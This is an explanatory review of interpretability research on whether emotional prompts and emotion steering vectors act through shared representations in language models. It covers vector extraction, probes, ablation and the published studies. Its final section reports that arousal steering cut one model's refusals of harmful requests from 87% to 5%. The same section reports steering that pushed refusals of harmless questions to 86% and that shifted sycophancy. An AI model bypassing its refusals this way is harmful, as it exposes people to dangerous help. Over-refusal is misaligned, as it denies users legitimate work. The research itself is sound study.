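# Whether emotional prompts and emotion steering vectors act on shared internal representations

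## Emotional prompts, emotion vectors and what sharing a representation would mean

Emotional prompts and emotion vectors are two ways of pushing a large language model towards an emotion. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An emotional prompt is input text that, for example, tells the model to answer angrily, says that the user's career depends on the answer, or describes a death in the family. An emotion vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal activations while it runs. A well-chosen vector makes the reply angry or sad even when nothing in the prompt asks for that.

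An emotional prompt and an emotion steering vector can both lead to an angry paragraph, but this doesn't show that they act through the same internal state. If an emotion vector is active after an emotional prompt, the prompt may have made the model sad or afraid in some functional sense. But a model also has to track emotions unrelated to its own reply, because predicting what a frightened character does next requires some record that the character is frightened. Comparing prompts with steering is one way to tell whether an activation only records fear in the text or also makes the answer fearful. Here, an emotion is a representation that affects what the model writes or chooses, whether or not the model feels anything.

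### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The usual account of how the layers fit together comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. It does no computing itself but carries information between layers, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

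Leaving aside a rescaling step, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, write a layer as two additions to the stream x:

x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Every token has its own residual vector, and attention moves information between tokens. According to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), attention at a given token can draw on that token and all earlier ones, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) can use only the current token.

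Each activation comes from a particular layer and a particular token, and both matter. Only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole prompt, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats that position as the natural place for any computation that depends on the full input. In a conversation, the last token is often the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. By then the model has processed everything the user wrote, so researchers can use the activation there to estimate the tone of the reply before the model generates it.

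Individual numbers in the stream mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it, would not change the model's behavior. Meaning can instead lie in a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the coordinates, and in how far an activation extends along it. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers* has 4,096 coordinates per token, so two states can agree along one direction and differ along thousands of others.

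### Making a vector, adding it and reading it

Finding a direction for an emotion takes little more than subtraction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an early version, Activation Addition, which subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite ("Love" minus "Hate"), and later variants that average over many examples and give sturdier vectors. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, applied the averaging form to emotions. They started from 211,225 short texts with labels for 27 emotions or for neutrality, kept those with a single emotion label, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. At every layer they then computed, for each emotion e,

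v(e) = (mean activation over texts with emotion e) − (mean activation over neutral texts)

Subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the average for angry texts cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as English grammar. Suppose activations had three coordinates instead of thousands. If angry texts averaged (3, 2, 5) and neutral texts averaged (2, 2, 5), the anger vector would be (1, 0, 0).

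The choice of what to subtract changes what an emotion vector represents. If the baseline is neutral text, an anger vector includes whatever separates emotional from unemotional writing in general. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories to build emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They subtracted the mean over all the emotions instead, which removes what the emotions have in common. Neither method guarantees that a vector represents only the emotion. If the angry texts contain more swearing than the others, part of the anger vector represents swearing.

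The layer the vectors are taken from matters at least as much. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity between vectors for twenty emotions in a small 24-layer model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the layers, so the vectors were nearly identical there. It fell to 0.36 at the halfway point and rose to 0.93 at the last layer. The paper attributes this to features of the current token dominating the early layers and features of the next token dominating the final ones, with the emotion signal strongest in between.

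To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and token, and α sets the strength. Activations vary in size between layers and between models, which makes α hard to interpret on its own, so researchers scale it. Wang and colleagues multiply by the root mean square of the activation and use α = 8. Sofroniew and colleagues give strengths as a fraction of the average activation length, usually well below 1. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Wang and colleagues used, an α of 8 comes to roughly a seventh of the activation's length, so the two papers' strengths are closer than they look.

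The same vector can serve as a probe, a simple readout that estimates some property from an activation. The plainest probe is a projection, the distance that the activation extends along the vector:

p = h·v / |v|

A probe can also be a small classifier. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained two-layer networks to predict one of seven categories (six emotions and neutral) from models' activations, without changing the models' own weights. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right 14% of the time at the input, which is chance, 64% a quarter of the way through the layers, and 80% three quarters of the way through. These results show where the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

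A probe that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the representation is absent. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes two ways an emotion could be invisible to any linear readout of the residual stream. It might be encoded in a combination of several directions, or it might be held in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for attention to look up. In the second case, the model could store the emotion at the words that evoked it and retrieve it only when it is relevant to a later token. Until then, a probe at the later tokens would read close to zero.

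To compare a prompt with a vector, one needs the prompt's effect in the same units. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, show how to get it, in work on traits such as sycophancy (flattering agreement) and not on emotion. They let the model answer under the steering prompt. Then they run the very same answer through the model again behind the original prompt, and subtract token by token:

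shift = h(with the added text) − h(without it)

Because the words of the answer are identical in both runs, the difference comes from the prompt alone. When the added text is emotional, this difference is the prompt-induced shift, and we can compare the two routes by asking whether it resembles αv. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt causes a large shift at some tokens and very little at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

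### Three kinds of emotional prompt

Emotional prompts take at least three forms. An emotion instruction tells the model to answer as if it felt a named emotion. Wang and colleagues use "Always reply in anger" in an example where the user reports a team brainstorming session that went well, so all the anger has to come from the instruction. An emotional situation describes events without requesting an emotion. In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, the user writes "My dog passed away this morning after fourteen years together" and wonders what to do with his things. An emotional appeal stresses the importance of a task without otherwise changing it, as in "This is very important to my career".

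These kinds of prompt give a model different reasons to represent an emotion. The instruction specifies the tone of the reply, the situation implies something about the user, and the appeal conveys high stakes but hardly any particular feeling. Finding that one kind matches an emotion vector is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Li, Wang and colleagues made emotional appeals a research topic in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). They wrote eleven additions based on psychological work about self-monitoring, confidence and emotion regulation, put them one at a time at the end of ordinary task prompts, and tested six models on 45 tasks. They reported that this method, EmotionPrompt, produced relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on a selection of tasks from the harder BIG-Bench. In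 a separate study with 106 participants, it raised ratings of GPT-4's open-ended answers by 10.9%.

The average gains are much smaller than the headline figures. On Instruction Induction without worked examples in the prompt, mean accuracy across the six models was 51.65% with the plain prompts and 51.98% with an emotional addition, averaged over all eleven additions. Counting only the best-scoring addition raised it to 55.24%. Three of the six models, including GPT-4, did worse on average with the emotional text than without it. With five worked examples, the average gain was larger, at about two points. On BIG-Bench, where zero represents random guessing, the plain prompts averaged 10.16 and the emotional ones 10.61. Because these scores are so low, small changes in them are large in percentage terms.

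Later tests have mostly found little effect. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried the career sentence, threats and bribes on five models, which answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times. They saw no strong effects, and the one statistically significant difference they cite for the career sentence was four percentage points, in Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short first-person emotional statement before each question, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here". On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 scored 95.0% without a statement and between 94.6% and 95.1% with each of six emotions. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference on medical questions. Accuracy changed most on a test of social reasoning, where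 it rose for some models and fell for others.

There is evidence on the other side. In an exploratory study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel and Liang (2026) found that joyful and encouraging prompts made answers more accurate and less toxic, but also more sycophantic. The effect may depend on how much of the text is emotional. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote entire problems in an emotional voice while keeping every quantity intact, and accuracy across eighteen models fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Unemotional paraphrases did not cause this drop, and rewriting the emotional versions in neutral prose recovered most of the lost accuracy.

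Accuracy is a poor measure of what happens inside a model, though, because an emotional appeal might shift the activations considerably in a direction that arithmetic never uses. Dokme and colleagues found that, in four models, emotional rewriting moved the final-layer activations three to four times as far from the original as paraphrasing or neutralising did. They measured only distance, which leaves open whether the activations moved towards where an emotion vector would have sent them.

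### Four meanings of "shared"

Suppose an emotional prompt shifts the activation at some token by (3, 4, 0), and the anger vector is again the toy vector (1, 0, 0). Saying that the prompt and the vector share a representation could mean at least four things, each stricter than the one before.

The weakest sense of sharing a representation is that the same probe responds to both the prompt and steering. The prompt's shift has a projection of 3 onto the emotion vector. Steering at strength 3 produces the shift (3, 0, 0), which has the same projection, so the probe can't distinguish the two. This result is informative because the probe might not have responded to the prompt at all. But it only shows that the shifts match in one dimension, and in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions they could still differ in the other 4,095.

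More demanding is that the directions are similar. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The shift (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so its cosine with the anger vector is 3/5, or 0.6. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the squared length that lies along the vector, here 9/25, or 36%. The other 64% is perpendicular to it. The steered and prompted states differ by (0, 4, 0), a gap of length 4, compared with the 3 they have in common. Stronger steering widens the gap to about 4.5 at strength 5, where the two shifts are equally long.

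A cosine of 0.6 is far above chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But it is hard to interpret without a baseline from other emotions, because two different emotions may have a cosine just as high. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) provides such a baseline for a speech model, where the same emotion can be extracted from different groups of speakers. Anger from one group had a cosine of 0.65 with anger from the other and 0.60 with surprise, so a prompt that had a cosine of 0.6 with that anger vector might just as well have evoked surprise. Sadness was much better separated, with a cosine between groups 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

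Some studies compare two sets of vectors by representational similarity, which is a looser test than the cosine because it compares only which emotions lie close together and which lie far apart within each set. Suppose one set has joy at (1, 0, 0, 0), grief at (−1, 0, 0, 0) and rage at (0, 1, 0, 0), and a second set has joy at (0, 0, 1, 0), grief at (0, 0, −1, 0) and rage at (0, 0, 0, 1). In both sets, joy and grief are 2 apart and rage is about 1.4 from either. The patterns match perfectly, but each vector is at right angles to its counterpart, so a probe built from one set would give zero on the other.

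Much of any such match probably comes from two broad dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). The psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle on these axes in 1980, and Sun and colleagues recovered a similar circle from the emotion vectors of three open models, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. Two sets of vectors that both separate pleasant from unpleasant and calm from agitated will therefore resemble each other to some degree, whatever else they encode. Likewise, a probe that mainly tracks valence will respond to both fear and sadness, because both are unpleasant.

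The remaining two meanings concern what the model does with the state, and geometry alone can't settle them. One is that the prompted state and the steered state can replace each other. The basic tool for testing this is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another, at the same layer and token, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If an activation from the angry-prompt run makes the neutral run's output angry, that activation carried at least part of the prompt's effect. To test for sharing, a researcher would replace the prompt's shift with αv and check whether the output stays the same.

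In the toy case, the answer depends on what the later layers respond to. If they respond only to the first coordinate, they receive 3 from the prompt and 3 from steering, and the swap makes no difference. If they respond to the sum of the first two coordinates, they receive 7 from the prompt and 3 from steering, even though the vectors, the cosine and the gap are unchanged.

The strongest meaning is that removing the direction abolishes the effect of the prompt. Removal, or ablation, subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along the vector:

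h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

This turns the prompt's shift from (3, 4, 0) into (0, 4, 0). The prompt no longer affects layers that respond only to the first coordinate, while layers that respond to the sum still receive 4 of the original 7. Removal needs a control, because deleting anything from a network can disturb it. Wang and colleagues switched off neurons and attention heads (the units that carry out attention) instead of deleting a direction. They repeated each test on randomly chosen neurons and heads, and switching those off made almost no difference.

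A vector can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. Wang and colleagues distinguish between removing a component, which tests whether it is necessary for an emotional response, and stimulating it, which tests whether it is sufficient. A vector might be sufficient to produce anger while the prompt can also produce it by a second route, in which case swapping works and removal fails. Similar effects also don't require similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for the same behaviours, built with different prompt formats, steered about equally well on average even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

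The mismatch in the example, (0, 4, 0), also has several possible interpretations. It might represent emotion that the vector failed to capture, such as arousal if the vector mostly encodes valence. It might instead represent the topic of the emotional text, the presence of an instruction in it, or who is feeling the emotion.

### Reading an emotion and adopting it

That last possibility bears on whether the model has read the prompt's emotion as content or adopted it. A model reads an emotion as content when it represents the emotion as a fact about the text, the user or a character. It adopts the emotion when the represented emotion governs its own reply and choices, including on matters the emotional text did not mention.

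A user might write in a panic about a lost passport and, in the same message, ask which of two phone contracts is the better deal. A researcher could take readings with a fear probe at three places.

| Where the probe reads | If the model reads the fear as content | If the model adopts the fear |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words about the passport | Fear is high | Fear is high |
| The Assistant colon | The tone that suits the reply, perhaps calm | Fear is high |
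| The comparison of phone contracts | A trace at most, and the same recommendation a calm user would get | Fear is present, and the recommendation shifts, say towards the safer contract |

Readings at the user's own words can't show whether a model has adopted the user's panic, since a model that merely follows the text must also represent the panic there. Readings at the colon after "Assistant" are better, but only for prompts where the user's emotion differs from that of a fitting reply, as when a panicked user needs reassurance. When someone reports a death, a fitting reply is sombre, so sadness at the colon would be expected even from a model that has adopted nothing. Emotion instructions pose a different problem, because a model told to reply angrily should show anger at the colon whether or not the anger affects more than style. A choice that the instruction did not cover, such as which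 contract the model recommends, would help distinguish these cases.

The unrelated task is the most informative of the three places, but also the hardest to interpret from probes alone. Zhang and Zhong found that the tone of an opening text remains detectable for hundreds of tokens afterwards. This is equally compatible with the model having adopted the emotion and with it merely representing the tone of text still in its context. A low reading is also ambiguous, because the model may use attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest after finding no standing emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence therefore has to include the model's recommendation as well as the probe readings.

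Steering provides a comparison for that evidence. Suppose a fear vector at strength 3 makes the model recommend the safer contract, and the panicked message produces the same probe reading of 3 but doesn't change the recommendation. Then that reading wasn't enough to determine the model's choice, and the part of the prompt's shift that the probe didn't measure needs explaining. That part may mark the fear as the user's, and later layers may use the mark to keep the fear from affecting the advice.

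## Vectors taken from models told to express an emotion

The most direct evidence that a prompt and a vector can act through the same state comes from work on emotion instructions. Wang and colleagues told a model to reply in anger, sadness or another emotion, and computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, about nine in ten replies still expressed the intended emotion. However, because the vectors came from runs with the instruction, the method itself produced some of the match between prompt and vector.

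### From the instruction to the vector

The researchers wanted the model to express every emotion about the same events, so that the effects of the events would cancel out. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20 neutral first-person scenarios in each of eight everyday areas, such as work, health and travel. Each scenario got a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, making 480 event descriptions. In the example they gave GPT-4o-mini, someone submits a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes the milestones or asks for a new version. They forbade explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "sad" in the descriptions.

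Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer open model from Meta, then answered every description six times, once for each emotion. The system message (a standing instruction that precedes the user's text) was "Always reply in anger", or the same with sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the emotion, with manual checks, and 98.85% of the replies passed. This test is fairly lenient because GPT-4o-mini was given the target emotion and only had to answer yes or no.

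For the replies that passed, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the input. At each layer, for event g and emotion e, they computed

d(g, e) = h(g, e) − (mean of h(g, ·) over the six emotions)

v(e) = (mean of d(g, e) over all events), rescaled to length 1

The six prompts for an event differ only in the word that names the emotion. Subtracting their mean removes what they share, including the event and the common instructions. The remainder, averaged over events, is the shift caused by writing "anger" in the prompt instead of one of the other five words.

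Before any subtraction, the activations for the six emotions begin to form separate clusters at layer 9. By layer 12, anger lies close to disgust and sadness close to fear, while happiness and surprise stand apart.

### Steering without the instruction

To test the vectors, Wang and colleagues generated another 480 event descriptions by the same procedure. They removed the emotion instruction and added the vector at the last token of the user's message in each of layers 11 to 20. The replies matched the target emotion in 91.22% of cases, compared with 98.96% with the instruction. Most of the gap came from surprise, which the model expressed in only 67.71% of replies when steered toward it, while the other five emotions averaged 96%. A third of the events were good news and another third were neutral, so the events can't explain most of the anger or sadness in the replies.

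Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, extracted directions from prefixes such as "Answer with joy" in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and used them to steer 25 of its attention heads. A separate emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the steered replies and 53.1% of the instructed ones. Compared with instruction, steering raised the recognition rate for joy from 49.0% to 87.8% but lowered it for anger from 55.1% to 24.5%. Factual accuracy stayed near 90% on average but was lower for sadness and disgust. For these emotions, steering corrupted some names, such as changing Alexander Graham Bell to "Alexander Bonniweeper".

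A vector that does much better or much worse than the instruction it came from probably isn't reproducing the instruction's whole effect. Part of the difference may be strength, which the researcher chooses when steering and the model determines when following a prompt.

### Neurons and attention heads

Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that write the emotion into the residual stream. A neuron in an MLP has an activation, which varies with the input, and a fixed vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. Its contribution to an emotion is therefore

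c(j) = g(j) × (w(j)·v(e))

where g(j) is the activation of neuron j and w(j) the vector it writes. A neuron with an activation of 2 whose vector extends 0.5 along the anger direction contributes 1. The researchers averaged these contributions over the successful runs and ranked the neurons in each layer. For attention heads they used an intervention instead. They switched off one head at a time and ranked the heads by how far the projection onto the emotion vector fell.

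Next they put the instruction back and switched off the top-ranked components at the last token, using the new events. Their emotion score was the projection onto the emotion vector, summed over all layers. The score dropped sharply when they switched off the top two to four neurons in each layer, and switching off up to 128 per layer lowered it only a little more. Switching off heads also lowered the score steeply at first and then had little further effect.

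The opposite experiment, called enhancement, used prompts with no emotion instruction. For each neuron or head, the experiment took the average activation under one emotion and subtracted the average under all six. Adding these differences to only a few top-ranked neurons or heads raised the emotion score steeply.

Finally, they assembled a "circuit" for each emotion, averaging ten components per sublayer across the model's 56 sublayers (an attention and an MLP sublayer in every layer). Every sublayer received a minimum number of components, and the rest went to sublayers where a small change moved the model's final state furthest in the emotion's direction. Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap of 0.056 out of 1) but many attention heads (0.454). Adding the same activation differences to these circuits produced the target emotion in 99.65% of replies, including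 every reply in the surprise condition.

### The replication in Qwen

The researchers repeated the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger open model from Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of test replies that matched the target emotion, rounded to whole numbers. For the Qwen circuits, they doubled the size of the added differences.

| Emotion | Llama, instruction | Llama, vector | Llama, circuit | Qwen, instruction | Qwen, vector | Qwen, circuit |
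|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 | 18 |
| Sadness | 100 | 96 | 100 | 87 | 5 | 57 |
| Happiness | 97 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 93 | 87 |
| Fear | 100 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 41 |
| Surprise | 98 | 68 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Disgust | 99 | 94 | 100 | 88 | 4 | 100 |

Instructing Qwen to express an emotion worked for all six emotions, but steering it with vectors worked for only two. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist being steered towards negative emotions. But their circuit produced disgust every time, so Qwen doesn't resist every internal intervention that promotes a negative emotion. An informal LessWrong post, *i gave llms emotional damage*, shows the same model cursing and lamenting when steered with vectors from contrasting system prompts. The post used only one request, to comfort someone whose dog had died, and stronger steering reduced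 the replies to gibberish, so it is only an illustration. Still, a poor choice of layers or steering strength could explain the vectors' failures equally well.

The success of the Qwen circuits also depended on whether the event had a good or bad outcome. The sadness circuit produced a sad reply to 96% of the bad outcomes but only 32% of the good ones. The happiness circuit produced a happy reply to all of the good outcomes and 60% of the bad ones. An instruction to be sad succeeded in 87% of all cases, so it must have produced sad replies to many good outcomes. One possible reason for the difference is that the activation differences, like the vectors, leave out whatever the six instructions have in common, which could include a signal to show the emotion regardless of what the user has said.

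The removal results are mixed too. Switching off two random neurons per layer lowered Qwen's emotion score by 0.27, while switching off the top two for each emotion lowered it by between 71 and 200. The loss did not plateau, and for anger it grew from 100 with two neurons per layer to 837 with 512. Switching off a small number of chosen attention heads did not reliably lower the score more than switching off random ones. One random head per layer lowered it by 129, more than the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. With eight heads, the chosen ones lowered it by 434 to 562 and the random ones by 323.

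### How much of the match is built in

These vectors automatically count as sharing a representation with the prompt if sharing means that the same probe responds to the prompt and to steering, or that the two cause shifts in similar directions. Each vector is the average of the shifts that the instructions caused, so those shifts must, on average, point along it. Testing on new events changes little because the instructions stay the same.

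Llama still replied angrily when the vector replaced the instruction. This wasn't guaranteed, because the angry runs could have differed from the others in a way that had no effect on the reply. For example, the last token might have carried a trace of the word "anger" while the model got its tone by attending to the instruction each time it wrote a new word. With the instruction deleted, the model could not have done that. At least part of the change the instruction causes at the last token is therefore enough to produce an angry tone, which is the best answer to the charge of circularity.

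However, vectors can be enough to make a model express an emotion without reproducing the state that a prompt produces. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 discards the size of the original shift, and adding them at ten successive layers could change the activations far more than any instruction does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found such a gap in two unemotional tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They compared prompts containing correct worked examples with prompts whose answers they had shuffled. The vectors that made the model perform the task after a shuffled prompt were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations on the two kinds of prompt, and vectors of natural size had hardly any effect. Copying the natural activation into a single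 layer also achieved less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying it into that layer and every later one.

This objection applies less to the circuit result in Llama than to the 91.22% figure, because the circuit experiment added to each neuron or head the average difference that the instruction had made, without magnifying it. The total change may still have been too large, because changing an early layer already affects later neurons, which then received their own additions. In Qwen, even doubling the differences wasn't enough to produce anger.

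Steering can't support the removal results, because they concern whether the emotion vector is necessary. In the removal experiment, the score was the projection onto the emotion vector, and the researchers had chosen which neurons to switch off by their contributions to that same projection. If an MLP adds 10 along the anger direction and its top two neurons supply 4 of that, switching them off necessarily lowers the projection directly after that layer by 4. Random neurons mostly supply close to nothing, so switching them off as a control is almost guaranteed to have little effect. The experiment could still test whether later layers make up for the loss, and the fall in the total score suggests that they don't do so fully.

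The removal tests also don't show whether the replies became less angry, because the researchers didn't score any text in them. The instruction was still in the context, and the components were removed only at the last token of the input. The model could still have drawn on the word "anger" while generating the reply and produced an angry tone. Researchers could test whether the instruction's effect depends on these components by switching them off throughout the reply and having the same judge rate the text.

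### The emotion or the word for it

Even if the instruction and the vector share a state, that state may represent something other than anger. In the mean-subtracted data, a linear probe separated the six emotions perfectly at layer 0, the first layer. At that depth, the last token can have picked up little from the instruction beyond which emotion word it contained. Once the mean subtraction has removed the event, a probe can tell the six words apart whether or not the model has computed anything about emotion. The vectors for layers 11 to 20 may represent much more than the word, but the method doesn't remove the word's effect on them.

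In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang and colleagues argue that because their input texts contain no emotion words, any differences in activation must come from the emotion mechanism. The event descriptions contain no emotion words, but the system message does, and it is the only part of the prompt that varies.

In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) notes that instructions to express an emotion name the emotion being studied. A probe that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or only the word "furious", and Keeman argues that steering vectors inherit this ambiguity. To separate the two, Keeman wrote 192 short scenes that evoke an emotion without naming it, each with a neutral counterpart. In one scene, a man discovers his brother's signature on the withdrawals that emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral counterpart, the fund has grown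 by 4%.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), an earlier study with a smaller set of such scenes, makes the objection less worrying. The six models it tested distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly without emotion words, though identifying the particular emotion became slightly harder. But this shows how models read scenes, whereas the Llama vectors came from a request about how to write.

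The steering result partly answers the objection, because the judge found the tone angry, and a bare trace of the word "anger" might be expected to make the model mention anger instead. But the vector could still encode a compressed form of the instruction, something like "reply angrily". Llama would then sound angry for the same reason whether prompted or steered, and the shared representation would be a requested style. Wang and colleagues take exclamations such as "Whoa?!" as a sign that the model generates the emotion internally instead of complying with a cue, but a compressed instruction would produce the same exclamations.

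One useful control would be to put the word "anger" in the system message without asking for anger, for example as a vocabulary item, and test whether the resulting vector steers as well. Another would be to request the tone without naming it, for example by asking the model to reply like someone whose car has just been stolen. Researchers could also avoid the instruction altogether by taking the vector from passages the model only reads. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* takes vectors both from such passages and from stories the model writes.

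### Why appeals and situations need their own tests

These vectors come from contrasts between six named emotions, but an emotional appeal neither names an emotion nor asks for one. Even if an appeal changes the model's state, the vectors may not capture the change.

The method removes most of the model's representation of an emotional situation, which is what we want to study. When a user's report is rejected, a mildly emotional situation, the model may well represent the user's disappointment. But that disappointment is present under all six instructions, so subtracting their mean cancels most of it along with the rest of the event. The resulting sadness vector reflects what the model does when told to sound sad, and might have little in common with what it does when a user has a reason to be sad.

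A researcher could run the same 480 events with no emotion instruction and check whether bad outcomes move the model's activations along the sadness vector, and how the size of that shift compares with the one the instruction produces.

These experiments also do not show that the model adopted the emotion it expressed, because they included no unrelated choice like the one between phone contracts. The replies were at most two sentences long and responded to the event the user had just described. The judge rated only their tone.

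## Emotional appeals and movement along valence and arousal

Vectors for separate emotions might miss most of what an emotional appeal does. Valence and arousal allow a more general comparison because every activation has some position on both scales. Sun and colleagues represented valence and arousal as directions in the residual stream, steered three models along them, and measured where short emotional sentences moved a model's activations. They suggest that emotional prompts and steering share a mechanism, but they didn't test whether the sentences take effect by moving the model along these directions, and some of their results count against that explanation.

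### From 27 emotions to two axes

The starting point was the set of 27 emotion vectors with neutral text as the baseline. The texts come from GoEmotions, a labelled collection of comments from the discussion site Reddit. At each layer, Sun and colleagues subtracted the mean of the 27 vectors from each of them. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Keeping the top k directions, u(1) to u(k), gives each emotion k coordinates:

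z(e) = [(v(e) − v̄)·u(1), …, (v(e) − v̄)·u(k)]

where v̄ is the mean of the 27 vectors.

To find out which combination of these coordinates tracks valence, the researchers needed a valence score for each emotion, and they got it by asking the model. It rated the name of each emotion from −1 to +1 for valence and for arousal, in three differently worded prompts whose results they averaged. Llama 3.1-8B gave joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. Ridge regression then chose the weights β that minimise

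Σ (z(e)·β − y(e))² + λ|β|²

Here y(e) is the emotion's score minus the average score, and the sum runs over the 27 emotions. The first term measures how badly the weighted coordinates predict the scores. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder to fit accidents of such a small data set. The valence axis is the same weighted combination of the component directions, rescaled to length 1:

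w(V) ∝ β(1)u(1) + … + β(k)u(k)

The researchers found the arousal axis in the same way and made the two axes perpendicular.

In Llama, the emotions' positions on the valence axis correlated with the model's valence ratings at r = 0.97, and their positions on the arousal axis correlated with its arousal ratings at r = 0.87. Valence is easy to find, since the first principal component alone reached 0.89, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Two Qwen models gave similar results. Using human ratings instead of the model's raised the arousal correlation in Llama to 0.95.

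These correlations are inflated because the regression was fitted to those same 27 scores. A better test used 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal. The words' positions on the valence axis correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 in the best layer, but the best correlation for arousal was 0.23, or about 5% of the variance. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which an isolated word lacks. That may well be right, but the arousal axis still has much weaker support than the valence axis.

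In the model's ratings, only two of the 27 emotions scored below zero on arousal, sadness and disappointment, and both are unpleasant. Relief scored lowest among the pleasant emotions, at exactly zero. Moving down the arousal axis may therefore mean becoming dejected more than becoming calm.

Other work disagrees about how these emotions are arranged. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to them, and Sofroniew and colleagues' findings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest a circle. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit collection with other models and found a V, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. In a V, arousal rises with the strength of the emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*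 offers a partial explanation for the trouble with arousal. In a Gemma model, the second principal component didn't match arousal with 27 emotions, but it did with 161 (r = 0.64). The paper also cites work by Van der Ben and colleagues in which the arousal axis depended on the texts used to find it.

### What steering along the axes did

Sun and colleagues steered at every layer and every token. To measure the effect on tone, they had a separate model rate replies to 130 neutral prompts, such as a request to continue a story in which the phone rings at 3 a.m., on scales from 1 to 5. At the highest strength, 0.45, valence steering made replies 0.75 points more pleasant in one direction and 0.73 points less pleasant in the other. Arousal steering raised intensity by 0.50 points in one direction but lowered it by only 0.16 in the other. Steering towards pleasantness also raised intensity by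 0.49 points, about as much as arousal steering did, so the two axes are not fully separate.

More surprisingly, steering along these axes strongly affected refusal. OKTest and XSTest measure how often a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Lowering arousal to −0.45 raised Llama's refusal rate from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, raising arousal to +0.45 cut refusals from 87% to 5%. Valence had a less consistent effect. Moderately negative valence steering raised HarmBench refusals to 94%, but steering to −0.45 lowered them to 30%.

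Steering also changed sycophancy. On political questions, Llama agreed with the user's stated views 78% of the time without steering, 61% with arousal at −0.30 and 84% with arousal at +0.30. Steering valence lowered the rate in both directions, to 47% at −0.30 and 68% at +0.30.

As controls, the researchers steered along nine random directions: three within the plane of the valence and arousal axes, three perpendicular to it and three unrestricted. Refusal stayed within two or three percentage points of the baseline for all nine. This rules out the possibility that any push of that size changes refusal. The result for the three directions within the plane is puzzling, though, because each mixes valence and arousal, and most such mixtures should change refusal noticeably.

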